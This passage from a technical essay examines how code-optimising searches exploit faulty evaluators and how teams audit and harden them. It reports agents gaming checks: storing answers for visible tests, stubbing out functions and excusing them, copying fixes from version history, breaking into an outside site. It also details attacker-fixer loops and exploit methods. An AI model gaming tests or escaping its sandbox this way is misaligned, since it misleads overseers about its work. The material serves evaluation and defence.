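A search also exaggerates small preferences. If 60% of reviewers prefer one style and 40% another, the first style scores only 0.41 higher, but a search that keeps the highest score will choose it every time, and the 40% will dislike every winner. Reviewers' choices may also reflect something other than quality. A model trained on accepted and rejected patches from many projects might learn which projects accept almost anything, so it is better to compare patches within one project.

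### Turning "make this module easier to maintain" into checks

Suppose a team has a 900-line invoicing module in which the same tax rules appear in three places. It wants a search to make the module easier to maintain without changing the invoices. The checks could look like this, with the quickest first:

| Check | What it can confirm | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The project's build, formatting and style rules | The code follows the written conventions | Conventions that nobody wrote down, as with `LOG_WARNING` |
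| Edits stay inside the module and its tests | The rewrite leaves other code alone | A better design that moves some code elsewhere |
| Old and new versions produce the same invoices on generated inputs | Behaviour is the same on those inputs | Whether the code is easier to change |
| Less duplication, and no function with a complexity above 10 | Fewer copies to update | Arbitrary splits, and similar-looking rules that ought to stay separate |
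| The module's tests catch planted faults | Later mistakes are more likely to show | Kinds of fault that nobody planted |
| A model judge applies a rubric for names and structure | Obvious problems of readability | Anything the rubric omits, and the judge's own biases |
| An agent carries out 20 planned changes on each version | Whether those changes have become easier for an agent | Unplanned changes, and how hard people find the code |

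FrontierCode checks an agent's new tests by running them on the old code, where they must fail. This works for a bug fix, but here the old module already produces the right invoices, so good tests should pass on both versions. A better check is to plant faults in the code and see whether the tests catch them.

The last row comes closest to the goal. *SWE-CI* (2026) likewise defines maintainability as getting future changes right. But the result is noisy. If an agent succeeds on about half of 20 changes, the difference in success rate between the two versions has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, assuming independent results. Such a test can reveal a large improvement or a severe decline, so it makes sense to use it only on the final candidates. The team should also hide the 20 changes from the search, or the search may select a module tailored to them.

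After all this, a maintainer still has to read the winner, and METR's figures suggest that a second maintainer might reach a different verdict.

### Whether the unchecked part matters

One side of the dispute holds that most valuable work can be broken into checkable parts. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for this in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They built 100 sequences of three tasks from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents attempted each later task twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from their own. The agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they started from their own changes.

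Most of that disadvantage came from ordinary test failures. Two-thirds of the agents' own starting points already failed tests from earlier tasks. The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed all of those tests and had not already solved the next task. In those cases, the agents did 2.7 points better on their own code, although the uncertainty range (−0.5 to +6.1) includes zero. The apparent maintainability problem may therefore be largely a problem of missing or failing tests.

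The result covers only small changes over a short period. The developers' typical change was 17 lines, and each sequence had only two later tasks, so problems that build up over years may not have appeared. Pan and colleagues also measured only how an agent's changes affected its own later work, and code that an agent can modify easily may still be tiring for a person to read.

METR's studies also lend this side some support. Maintainers rejected some patches for breaking other code or not fixing the problem, and better tests could catch both faults. METR also expects that better prompting could solve many of the style problems.

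The other side holds that the qualities that remain unchecked are the ones that matter. Lu and colleagues' claim that maintainers would approve any patch that meets FrontierCode's criteria seems too strong, because maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of the human patches their own projects had already merged. The medical answers in Mahmoud and colleagues' study are a more serious warning, because their rubric score rose while their correctness, relevance and conciseness fell.

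The two sides' evidence comes from different situations. Pan and colleagues studied agents that could not see the tests and were not optimising a score for maintainability, so the unmeasured qualities of their code reflected how the models usually write code. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model directly on the rubric score, so training favoured a higher score even at the expense of qualities the rubric left out. Breaking the goal into parts is therefore more reliable for judging a single patch than for guiding a long search.

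A team can add a check whenever a reviewer rejects a winner and can explain why. Once a maintainer has pointed out the problem with `LOG_WARNING`, a text search for direct writes to the error output would catch most repeats. This doesn't help when reviewers disagree about whether the code is good, because the team has to choose whose judgement to follow before it can write the check.

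## Finding loopholes before and during a search

Many of the faults described so far came to light only after a candidate had exploited them, as with the GPU kernels that returned the reference's answer. An audit looks for such faults on purpose. Part of it comes before the search, and part continues while the search runs, because new candidates may reach faults that earlier ones missed. The steps are:

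1. Put the evaluator's code, tests and answers where candidates can't read or change them.
2. Run candidates with known faults, along with correct ones of different designs, and see whether the verdicts are right.
3. Let a language model attack the evaluator, repair the faults it finds, and attack again.
4. Hold back some tests that differ in kind from the ones the search uses.
5. During the search, stop and investigate when a score jumps or looks too good.
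6. Read the winning program before anyone uses it.

### What a candidate can reach

A program that runs alongside the evaluator can often change the timer, the tests or the stored answers. The usual protection is to run the program in one container, copy its output to another, and score it there. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) automates this for AI agents' command-line tasks. Their system runs a reference solution, records which files it changes, and uses this to decide which files to copy to the verifier's container.

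The list of files that the system copies needs care. One task asked for a repair to Astropy, an astronomy library. At first, the system copied the whole project folder, so an agent's own test files could replace the genuine ones. It later copied only the file that needed repair.

Correct answers left on the candidate's machine are another risk. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) examined 3,810 runs in which agents had passed tasks from five benchmarks. A common violation was copying the developers' fix from the project's version history, which was still on the machine. Agents may also search beyond the machine. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. METR found that they had mainly been trying to understand the scorer.

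Adding a rule to the prompt does not remove the need for isolation. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in three machine-learning tasks, and seven models took them in 57% of runs on average. The rate was 60% with the ordinary prompt and 54% with an added rule about validation. GPT-5.4's rate fell the most, from 62% to 38%, but the rates for most of the other models hardly changed.

### Candidates with known faults

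For the sorting evaluator, the first set of bad candidates could include routines that return an empty list, return the input unchanged, drop duplicates or empty the list they receive. All of them should fail. The baseline, submitted unchanged as a candidate, should pass and match its own score within the timing noise. Several correct routines should also pass, including one that reorders records with equal dates.

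A set like this is too small to confirm the very low false-accept rate that a long search needs. But it catches faults that someone already knows about, so every exploit found later should be added to it.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a larger research collection of about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own faulty verifier, and a secure verifier checks the same programs. If a program passes the faulty verifier and fails the secure one, it may have used the exploit. But many such programs were genuine attempts to solve the problem, with bugs that the faulty verifier's limited tests had missed, so someone still has to look at the code. EleutherAI also suggests planting easily exploited problems, called canaries, to detect when a model in training starts to exploit faults. A code search could use the same idea, although EleutherAI has not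 yet reported how well canaries work.

### Letting a model attack and another repair

People think of only some of the ways to fool an evaluator, so it makes sense to have a language model look for more. AIChilles, described earlier, does this for workloads on which an evolved program gets worse. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, from June 2026, goes further and repairs the verifier as well:

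1. An attacker model tries up to three times to get full marks without doing the task.
2. If it succeeds, a fixer model studies the attempt and changes the verifier to reject it.
3. A solver model attempts the task honestly. If the changed verifier rejects its work, the system undoes the change.
4. The loop repeats until the attacker fails three times in a row or the budget runs out.

The attacker in the loop can read the verifier's code, which is meant to let a weaker model find faults that a stronger one might find without the code. On one KernelBench task, such an attacker achieved a reported speedup of 93,862 times. The score was the reference's running time divided by the candidate's, and the verifier did not check whether the candidate had altered the reference. A stronger model without access to the code did not find this fault in 49 attacks.

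The loop used Gemini 3 Flash, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro then tested the repaired verifiers:

| Benchmark | Attempt | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelBench | Attack using a published exploit | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Attack without hints | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench | Honest solution | 98% | 98% |
| Terminal-Bench | Attack using a published exploit | 50% | 39% |
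| Terminal-Bench | Attack without hints | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal-Bench | Honest solution | 76% | 65% |

The final KernelBench verifier needed an extra repair because it rejected every honest kernel in the test. To save time, the researchers had replaced the solver model with a fixed reference solution. The fixer then blocked PyTorch's standard way of loading custom kernels, which the reference didn't use. Relaxing two checks brought acceptance of honest kernels back to 98% without letting any of the attacks through.

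On Terminal-Bench, where a solver model did check each repair, the verifiers still accepted about one in seven fewer honest solutions after the repairs, a drop from 76% to 65%. In one task, which required a program to fit a statistical model, the fixer added a test that compared the program's gradients with a reference. The test caught programs that merely claimed to have finished fitting, but it also rejected correct ones that used a slightly different objective. In an optimisation search, such false rejections could rule out the most original candidates.

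Zeng and colleagues, a team that shares members with the previous one, published a stronger version in October. It first isolates the verifier, then tests each repair in three ways: a model reviews the change, the system replays earlier honest solutions, and a solver starts from scratch. They ran the loop with GPT-5.6 Luna on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks and tested the result with stronger models. The table shows the shares of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded.

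| Attempt | Original verifier | Isolated verifier | After the full loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack using published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack with the verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest solution | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

The tests on each repair kept the verifier from rejecting many honest solutions. Without them, acceptance of honest solutions fell to 71.2%. Isolation was also essential, since 82% of the attacks with published exploits still succeeded against a loop without it. But isolation alone did very little against an attacker who could read the verifier's code, and 63% of those attacks succeeded even against the full loop. On KernelBench, Opus 5's success rate fell to zero for the other two kinds of attack, but it was still 81% when the model could read the code.

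The low rates therefore apply only when the verifier's code is secret. Many benchmarks publish this code, and a coding agent can usually read the tests in the project it is changing. But the attackers in both studies were told to cheat, so an ordinary search would probably produce a smaller share of exploits.

Attacking again after each repair worked better than collecting attacks first and repairing once. When Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks per task before making a single repair, which they checked with the same tests, 83% of the attacks with access to the code still worked. In the Astropy task, the first repair relied on a comparison function that the submitted code could alter. The attacker exploited this in the next round, and the fixer then removed the dependence, which the single repair had left in place.

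### Tests that the search never sees

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a visible test suite can overstate a program's quality. Its 30 systems-programming tasks range from a parser with about 1,500 lines of code in the reference version to an operating-system kernel with about 110,000. The agent receives a specification and visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. Held-out tests check the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test does both in one query. The specification requires these combinations, so a complete program should pass both suites.

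One task was to write a C compiler. OpenAI's Codex agent produced a 2,900-line program that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the run, the agent had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search ranked candidates only by their scores on the visible tests, so it selected the program that returned stored answers.

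Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote parts that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't use columns that came from a join. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the "reward hacking gap". The term is misleading here because such a program is an incomplete attempt at the real task, though the result is just as bad for a user who sees only the visible score.

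The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the reference program's length, though length explained only about a fifth of the variation. More search steps did not reliably close the gap. Adding combinations of features to the visible tests reduced the gap from 35 points to 9 on one database task but increased it by 25 points on the C compiler.

Held-out tests can also miss a whole kind of requirement. Zhao and colleagues tested a separate 186,000-line C compiler, written by Claude Opus 4.6, that had passed a well-known suite of more than 900 test programs. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost all the difference came from invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. The well-known suite checks only that valid programs run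 correctly, so holding back part of it would not have exposed the fault.

Held-out tests, however, added very little in *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), which gave agents programming problems where they could easily store the expected answers or edit the tests. A model judge was already highly effective at detecting clear cases of reward hacking. The two results are compatible, because a judge can recognise a table of stored answers by reading the code but would have much more trouble detecting that a 30,000-line database mishandles one combination of features.

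### Visible gains that fail on the real task

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier study by Zhao and colleagues from a 2026 ICLR workshop, followed 100-step searches by three models on 43 GPU-kernel tasks and 10 algorithm-design problems. For kernels, the search used the speed of the kernel alone as its score, and the researchers then measured how fast whole models trained with it. For algorithms, the search used results on a few test cases, and the researchers then tested the solutions on the full set.

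On the kernel tasks, 73.8% of the optimisations improved the visible score without improving the real one, compared with 46.8% on the algorithm problems. More search made the problem worse on the kernels, where the share of tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100.

The study counts all of these cases as reward hacking, but some may be real improvements too small to measure. If a kernel takes up little of the training time, timing noise can easily hide the effect of speeding it up, and the study would then count the faster kernel as a hack. The figures are better evidence that visible gains poorly predict real benefit than they are of how often candidates exploit faults.

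The researchers also tried having the model look for signs of exploitation in the history of its own search. The table shows the share of optimisations that had a visible gain but no real gain.

| When the model reviewed its search | Kernels | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
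| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing 15% of steps helped with kernels, but reviewing 10% or 20% did not. This difference has no obvious explanation, so the improvement may not repeat. Reviewing each new best score also helped with kernels but made results worse on the algorithm problems. The reviews gave the model no new measurements, and the search still ranked candidates by the visible score. Running the real test on the leading candidates every ten steps or so would provide better evidence.

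### Suspicious scores and the winning code

A search should stop at once if it reports an impossible score, such as a kernel running faster than the hardware allows or a graph beating a proven optimum. A sudden jump is also worth investigating, like the one from 53% to 97% in the compiler search. These checks miss exploits that bring moderate gains, so someone still has to read the leading candidates.

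In *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them*, Shetty and Jain (2025) describe automating part of this reading for GSO, a benchmark in which models speed up real software projects. When a patch passes the tests for correctness and speed, their HackDetector gives GPT-5 the tests, an expert's patch, the model's patch and a short rubric. GPT-5 judges the patch several times independently, and HackDetector uses the majority verdict. The team tuned the rubric by checking hundreds of detected hacks by hand.

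On average, the detector classed 30% of the models' attempts as hacks, and 18% of all attempts were hacks that passed the correctness tests. Only 1% to 5% of attempts were hacks that passed the tests and also reached 95% of the expert's speedup. Even so, penalising them moved OpenAI's o3 from second to sixth place on the leaderboard. GSO now publishes the adjusted scores next to the ordinary ones.

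The cases show which checks were missing:

- One patch made the benchmark time a different copy of the NumPy library, because the evaluator never confirmed which copy it was running.
- Another made a data-validation library faster by removing the code that let users save certain objects to a file. No test covered that feature.
- A third tested whether a list of row numbers was consecutive by looking only at the first, middle and last. It accepted 0, 1, 2, 7, 4 and returned the wrong rows, but the tests contained no such list.

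The last patch could be an honest mistake, and Shetty and Jain concede that the boundary of reward hacking can be surprisingly ambiguous. All three patches are faulty, so a team choosing a program to deploy needs to reject them whether or not they count as reward hacking.

A model judge also misses exploits. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, collected 517 runs covering 54 kinds of exploit, and GPT-5.2 detected only 63%, according to Zhao and colleagues' summary. Luo and colleagues use a second judge to challenge the first one's verdict. To test this, two people classified each pass as honest, unearned or a deliberate violation. The judges' answer matched theirs on all 31 runs where the two people agreed, but the people disagreed on 8 others, so the hardest cases had no agreed answer to compare with.

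### How undetected cheating distorts a measurement

Exploits can also make it impossible to tell how capable a model is. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than with any public model it had evaluated on the same agent software. METR counts both exploiting bugs in the test environment and using methods that the task forbids. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts:

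| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

An evaluator that missed all the cheating would have counted it as success and produced an estimate at least 24 times METR's usual one. Counting cheating as failure biases the estimate downwards, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which explains the very wide interval. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

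A fall in detected cheating can be just as hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol had at least one confirmed violation on 68% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks that Luo and colleagues compared, while the later GPT-6 Astra had none. Of the 36 tasks that Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both passed, Fable 5 had violations on 67% and Fable 5.1 on 11%. The new models may cheat less, but they may also have had different opportunities to cheat, because Luo and colleagues did not equalise access to the network or to version histories. METR adds that if future models show much less misbehaviour, they may have learned to avoid detection.

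### Loopholes that nobody has tried

An audit can show that particular attacks fail, but not that every other attack would fail too. When Luo and colleagues repaired a SWE-bench Pro task, they removed a protected file from the version history, and the earlier lookup stopped working. But another readable copy remained on the machine, and an agent found it in one of seven new attempts. After they deleted that copy, no agent reached the file in the next set of runs. In a different benchmark, three models had downloaded the same robot description from different websites, so blocking one address would have left the others open. Cutting off network access closed them all. One of three new attempts by Fable 5 then solved the task honestly, while the other models' attempts all failed.

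The number of attempts also limits what an audit can find. The June loop counts a verifier as robust after three failed attacks in a row, but if each attack has a 10% chance of finding a fault, all three will miss it 73% of the time. A search usually makes far more attempts than the audit before it, so it can find faults that the audit missed. A deliberate attack is more likely to find a fault than an ordinary candidate, which makes up for some of this difference, but nobody knows how much.

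Some faults also cannot be fixed within the verifier. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Inside the container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so no check of the final state can show whether the agent overwrote the file first.

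## What changes in testing and engineering work

Most teams that run a search will build the evaluator from tests they already have. Developers wrote those tests to catch each other's mistakes, and a colleague who noticed a gap would normally fix it or mention it. A search that selects candidates using the same tests optimises for passing them, so candidates that exploit a gap can win. This affects what the tests need to cover, who should write them and who may change them.

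### Tests as objectives

In ordinary work, an untested feature is fairly safe, because nobody removes it without a reason. In a search for speed, removing it may be the easiest way to make the program faster, as with the GSO patch that deleted a saving feature. A team can look for untested features in advance by disabling features one at a time and running the tests. This check is still needed when test coverage is high. If all the tests pass with a feature disabled, the team has to write a test for it or accept that the winning program may lack it.

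One advantage of existing tests is that engineers wrote them before any candidate program existed, so they couldn't fit the expected outputs to a candidate's mistakes. Tests written during a search lack this independence, especially when one model writes both the code and the tests. It helps to have someone who isn't running the search approve the expected outputs based on the specification. When the top-ranked program exposes a gap in the tests, the team should add a test for it and run that test on the earlier candidates too, since the best sound program may be one the search ranked lower.

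Some tests will be wrong even when the search can't change them, so an agent that finds a faulty one needs a way to report it. The simplest arrangement is to put every test change in a separate pull request that the test's owner approves. The owner can rerun the baseline and the known bad candidates to see whether the change alters any verdict. A test change deserves at least as much attention as a change to the program, because it redefines what the search optimises for.

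### The Bun port

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser and has over 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated it from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days in May. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and supervised the translation, has an interest in the result because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

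Bun was written in Zig, which leaves programmers to release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so had repeatedly caused crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. The Zig code ran to 535,496 lines, excluding comments, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew it well would have needed about a year to translate it into Rust. He would never have started the translation that way, because the engineers could not have fixed bugs or added features in the meantime.

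The existing tests made the automated port practical. They were in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so they worked equally well whether Bun itself was in Zig or Rust. A full run on Linux made 1,386,826 comparisons in 60,624 tests. The work went as follows:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Other agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory.
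2. Agents translated three files as a trial.
3. About 64 agents at a time then translated the 1,448 files, keeping the original structure. One agent wrote each piece of code, two looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections.
4. The agents worked through about 16,000 compiler errors.
5. They ran the tests and repaired the code that failed. In two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.
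6. When every test passed on all six platforms, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands by hand, and merged the code.

Steps 1 to 5 ran as about 50 workflows, which are scripts that hand out tasks to agents and collect the results. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the output, and when something went wrong he changed the workflow instead of the code.

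When Sumner asked the agents to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to excuse the workarounds. Successful compilation was a poor objective because an empty function also compiles. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

The reviewing agents found bugs that the compiler missed. In one case, the new code passed a pipe (a channel between two programs) to a library that would close it a moment later, but freed the pipe's memory immediately. The library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. The reviewing agent saw only the changed lines, without the reasoning of the code's author, and had instructions to assume that the code was wrong.

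The tests also produced at least one false reject. One test required an error when Bun read a file with 25,000 nested tables, because the Zig version ran out of stack space, the memory set aside for function calls. The Rust version needed less stack space and read the file without an error, so it failed the test.

### What Bun's tests missed

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, all of which the team had fixed. He explains four:

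| What went wrong | Cause | When it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Live updating broke in some React projects | A necessary function call sat inside a check that Rust leaves out of release builds | In release builds only |
| Bun crashed while reading text | The old code ignored a leftover byte, and the Rust code stopped the program | On UTF-16 text with an odd number of bytes |
| Bun ran out of room for file names | An agent had left a placeholder in the code, which cut the limit from 8.4 million names to 270,272 | In very large projects |
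| The package name "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr" | The Rust code looked for colour markers after inserting the name, where the Zig code had done so before | When Bun printed a name as a link |

Most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Developers had little reason to test these places before, because the Zig version handled them correctly. Running both versions on generated inputs might have exposed the faults involving odd-length text and the stray letter. Finding the limit on file names required a deliberately enormous project, and finding the React fault required testing the build that users receive.

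The count of over a million comparisons is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a loop that repeats one comparison a thousand times adds a thousand to the count. A mutation score would be more informative. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test to make the suite pass. This matters, but someone could still have loosened a test's expected value. Comparing the test files from before and after would show whether that happened.

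The first stable version of Bun in Rust, 1.4.0, came out on 20 August. *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), the notes for the next release two weeks later, lists at least nine faults as regressions in 1.4.0. One caused network requests with a timeout of four seconds or less to time out early. Version 1.4.0 also added many new features, and the notes don't separate faults in those from faults in the port, so the port may have caused more than 19 faults.

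However, the new version fixed 128 bugs that users could reproduce in the last Zig release. One bug leaked about 3 MB of memory each time a program ran Bun's bundler, which combines source files. After 2,000 runs, the old version used 6.7 GB of memory and the new one used 0.6 GB. Both figures come from Bun's own team.

In *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely lists three conditions for repeating the project: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot on model use without knowing how well it will work. Few projects have such a test suite. Bun also had a complete working version to copy, which a team building something new does not have.

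### Other people's test suites

A project can also build against tests that another project wrote. Bun aims to run programs written for Node.js, an older and more widely used system, and its developers measure their progress with Node's own tests. According to *Bun 1.4* (2026), the announcement by Sumner and four colleagues, the number of Node test files that Bun passes rose from 1,450 in version 1.2.0 to 3,743 in version 1.4.0. These tests are a good independent check because Node's developers wrote them with no knowledge of Bun's code. They still miss some bugs, such as a regression in 1.4.0 that affected Bun's version of the Node function for deleting a folder and its contents, which some widely used packages depend on.

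The C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote, described earlier, is another 2026 example. Its main weakness was in handling invalid programs, which the outside test suite didn't cover. Such a suite covers what its authors needed to check, which may not be everything a new implementation needs checked.

If tests are enough to guide a rewrite, they become more valuable relative to the code. Mitchell Hashimoto, a software developer quoted in Willison (2026), said of the Bun port that programming languages used to lock projects in but increasingly don't. By the same reasoning, a company that publishes its tests gives competitors much of what they need to build a replacement.

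Some owners already withhold tests. The developers of SQLite, a free database, publish its code but license their most thorough test suite separately. They adopted this policy long before AI could rewrite a program, so AI didn't cause it, but it shows that withholding tests is workable. Withholding tests makes it harder for outside contributors to check their changes thoroughly. It also gives limited protection when the program is public, because a competitor can run the program on generated inputs and use the outputs as the expected answers.

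### Where the work moves

When code takes less time to write, more of it waits for someone to check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies this at a software company whose chief technology officer publicly set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

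| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times its starting level, but AI tools may not account for all of the increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools with that of coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate is that the tools raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. These methods may understate an effect that grows with experience, as this one seemed to. The gain was about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, where it could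 have been due to chance.

The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. If the shares in the table and the growth in volume are measured from the same starting point, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

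The company measured success by the number of merged pull requests, which reflected none of this. The count is similar to an evaluator that measures speed but not memory use. He and colleagues looked for signs that developers had inflated the count, for instance by splitting their work into smaller pieces, and found none.

They also found no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work stayed about level, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss many defects, service failures and maintenance problems. The share of reversals can also stay low because the total number of pull requests is growing fast. *Who Finishes the Job?*, which followed individual changes in open-source projects, did find that code written by agents received more fixes later.

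The trend in open-source work is similar but less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines AI-related repositories from 224 organisations. Another person reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and this share hardly changed. The review rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after the researchers adjusted for how much each contributor submitted or weighted contributors in other ways. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so AI can't explain the whole difference.

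### Why releases rise less than coding

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub and measured how much more finished software extra coding produced. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits (saved changes to code) by 40%, interactive agents brought the cumulative increase to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%. According to MIT Sloan, where Demirer works, this led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases.

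Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages that still depend on people. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. The standard economic formula shows what this implies. If AI work *A* and human work *H* both start at 1 and, as a simplifying assumption, matter equally, then an elasticity of 0.25 gives

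$$\text{output} = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Raising *A* to 2.8 while *H* stays at 1 increases output by 24%, and even unlimited AI work would increase it by only 26%. The gain therefore depends almost entirely on easing the bottleneck in the human stages.

Better verifiers would help if checking is the limiting stage, but much less if the main limit is deciding what to build. The study gives some reason to suspect the main limit is deciding what to build, because the number of new apps across four app stores rose moderately while total use did not rise. This could mean that the extra apps were not very useful, or that people had no more time to use them. Commits are also an imperfect measure of work, because an agent may save its changes more often than a person does.

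### Releasing an optimised program

Even a sound evaluator tests a program under conditions that someone chose, so the release should work as a further test. Google Cloud divides an AlphaEvolve evaluator into three tiers, which cover the period before release:

- **Validation** checks that a candidate runs and that it is acceptable to run, including its style, its security, its compliance with company rules and the outside services it uses.
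- **Verification** checks that it gives correct results and respects the constraints of the task.
- **Performance tests** measure whatever the search is meant to improve.

A person can't carry out a security review of 5,000 candidates, so the first tier needs automated checks during the search and a fuller review of the winner. For the winner, a careful team would then take these steps:

1. **Make the change small.** Replace one function at a time where possible, and keep the optimisation apart from other edits. If something fails, the team then knows what to remove.
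2. **Compare it with the old version.** Run both on recorded workloads that the search never used, and have a tool such as AIChilles look for inputs on which the new version is worse.
3. **Run both on live requests.** Send each request to the old and new versions, return only the old version's answer, and record any difference. The new version must not be able to send emails, charge customers or change shared data during this stage.
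4. **Release it to a small share of users.** Choose them at random and keep measuring the old version at the same time, since Monday's traffic may differ from Sunday's. Increase the share in stages, for example from 1% to 10%, 50% and 100%.
5. **Monitor it against limits set beforehand.** Include errors, response times, memory and cost, as well as the quantity that the search optimised.
6. **Go back to the old version if it crosses a limit.** Practise this before the release. If the new version stores data in a new format, make sure the old one can read it.
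7. **Add every failure to the evaluator.** Otherwise the next search may find the same fault again.

The rarer the fault a team wants to detect, the longer each stage should last. Suppose a service gets 10 million requests a day and the new version fails on one request in 100,000. With 1% of the traffic, the new version handles 100,000 requests a day and has a 63% chance of failing at least once on the first day, rising to 95% by the end of the third. The team will only detect the fault if its monitoring recognises the failure, which is easy for a crash and hard for a slightly wrong answer. Some faults also take time to become noticeable. Bun's 3 MB leak would be hard to notice after ten calls but obvious after a thousand.

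The Bun team did not follow the first step because Sumner judged that translating the program piece by piece would need too much temporary code. The team took the later steps more cautiously. Sumner merged the port on 14 May as a commitment to the new code, not as a release. From 17 June, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code ran on the Rust version. Willison confirmed this independently by finding an unreleased Bun version number and the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code. Volunteers could also install an early build, called a canary. The stable release came 14 weeks after the merge.

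Prisma, a company that hosts databases and applications, tested the early build on two faults that had affected its own service. Memory use stayed flat over 4,096 iterations, and database connections that used to get stuck after a server had been asleep now recovered. The company then launched a public trial of its service on the early build, because the stable version had faults that its customers would certainly meet. It claimed only that these particular failures had gone away. Prisma was promoting its own product in this account, but the method is good, because a user's past failures can serve as tests that the program's developer may not have.

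The port reached a very large number of users through Claude Code, but all of them were running the same application. Sumner writes that hardly anyone noticed the switch, which is good evidence that the port works for the parts of Bun that Claude Code uses, but much weaker evidence for the rest. A staged release should therefore include different kinds of use as well as more people.

### Whether people still need to read the code

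Engineers disagree about whether strong checks can replace reading every line in code review. Opponents hold that somebody must still understand the code, however well it scores.

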